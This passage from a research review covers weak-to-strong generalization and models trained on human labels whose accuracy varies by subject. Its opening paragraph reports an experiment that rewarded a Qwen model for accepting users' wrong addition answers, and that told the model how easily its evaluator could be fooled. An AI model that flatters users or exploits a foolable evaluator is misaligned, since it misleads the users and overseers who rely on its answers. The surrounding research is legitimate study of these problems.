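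The other task rewarded a Qwen model for accepting users' answers to addition problems, even wrong ones. With descriptions of how easily the evaluator could be fooled, the model averaged 73.8% accuracy under a strict evaluator, compared with 51.5% without them. But in three of the nine training runs, the model failed to learn the intended behaviour.

Writing such a description for the general practitioner requires knowing which diseases the doctor judges badly, and the evidence on confidence suggests that the doctor may not know. The experiments test a remedy but not the argument behind it, since they don't compare systematic errors with scattered ones.

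### Training on real human labels

A limited search found no weak-to-strong experiment that trained a student on human labels whose accuracy was known to differ between subjects. Work on the 100-class photographs comes close, because the human errors vary strongly by class, but Wei, Zhu and colleagues report only the students' average accuracy.

For language models, the nearest case is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). Its method uses no human labels. The model labels the examples itself, searching for a set of labels that it can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The paper compares this method with human supervision on several tasks, including guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task where models far outperform people.

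Five annotators were right on 60% of test examples for this task, but on only 53.8% of the 48 examples used as demonstrations for the model. The model was about 80% accurate when the demonstrations had true labels or the model's own labels, and much less accurate when they had the annotators' labels. Labels this close to chance carry little information, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a person is excellent in one subject and poor in another.

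Wen, Ankner and colleagues ran a larger experiment that bears on this indirectly. They trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model built from production-quality human labels and one with a reward model built without them. The two were about equal on average, but the assistant with human supervision was better at mathematics and code, and the other was better at chat and safety. The researchers suspect that the human labels were more accurate for mathematics and code. If so, the assistant inherited its supervisors' uneven accuracy across subjects, but the paper doesn't measure the labels' accuracy by subject.

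Most experiments use a weak model to simulate human supervision, the setup described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). Researchers can then use tasks with known answers, choose which inputs the supervisor gets wrong, and repeat the training with only that choice changed. This lets them test with small models whether a student copies clustered errors and whether abstention helps.

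Small supervisor models can't show how a person's errors are distributed across inputs, and they differ from people in ways that affect the proposed remedies. The small supervisors' confidence was typically a good guide to their accuracy in Burns and colleagues' experiments, whereas the medical interns' confidence was almost useless on difficult cases. The trust network of Uzunoğlu and colleagues needs the supervisor's internal representations, which aren't available for a person. The supervisor in the usual experiments also labels inputs without seeing the student's answer, but people who evaluate an AI system often do see its answer. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that this changes which mistakes people make.

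Part of the missing experiment could use these photographs, since both the workers' labels and the true labels are public. Someone could train a modern pretrained student on the workers' 100-class labels and compare its errors with theirs in each class. Pine trees, shrews and streetcars would be the most informative classes, because the student would have to predict a different label from the workers' most common one to be right.
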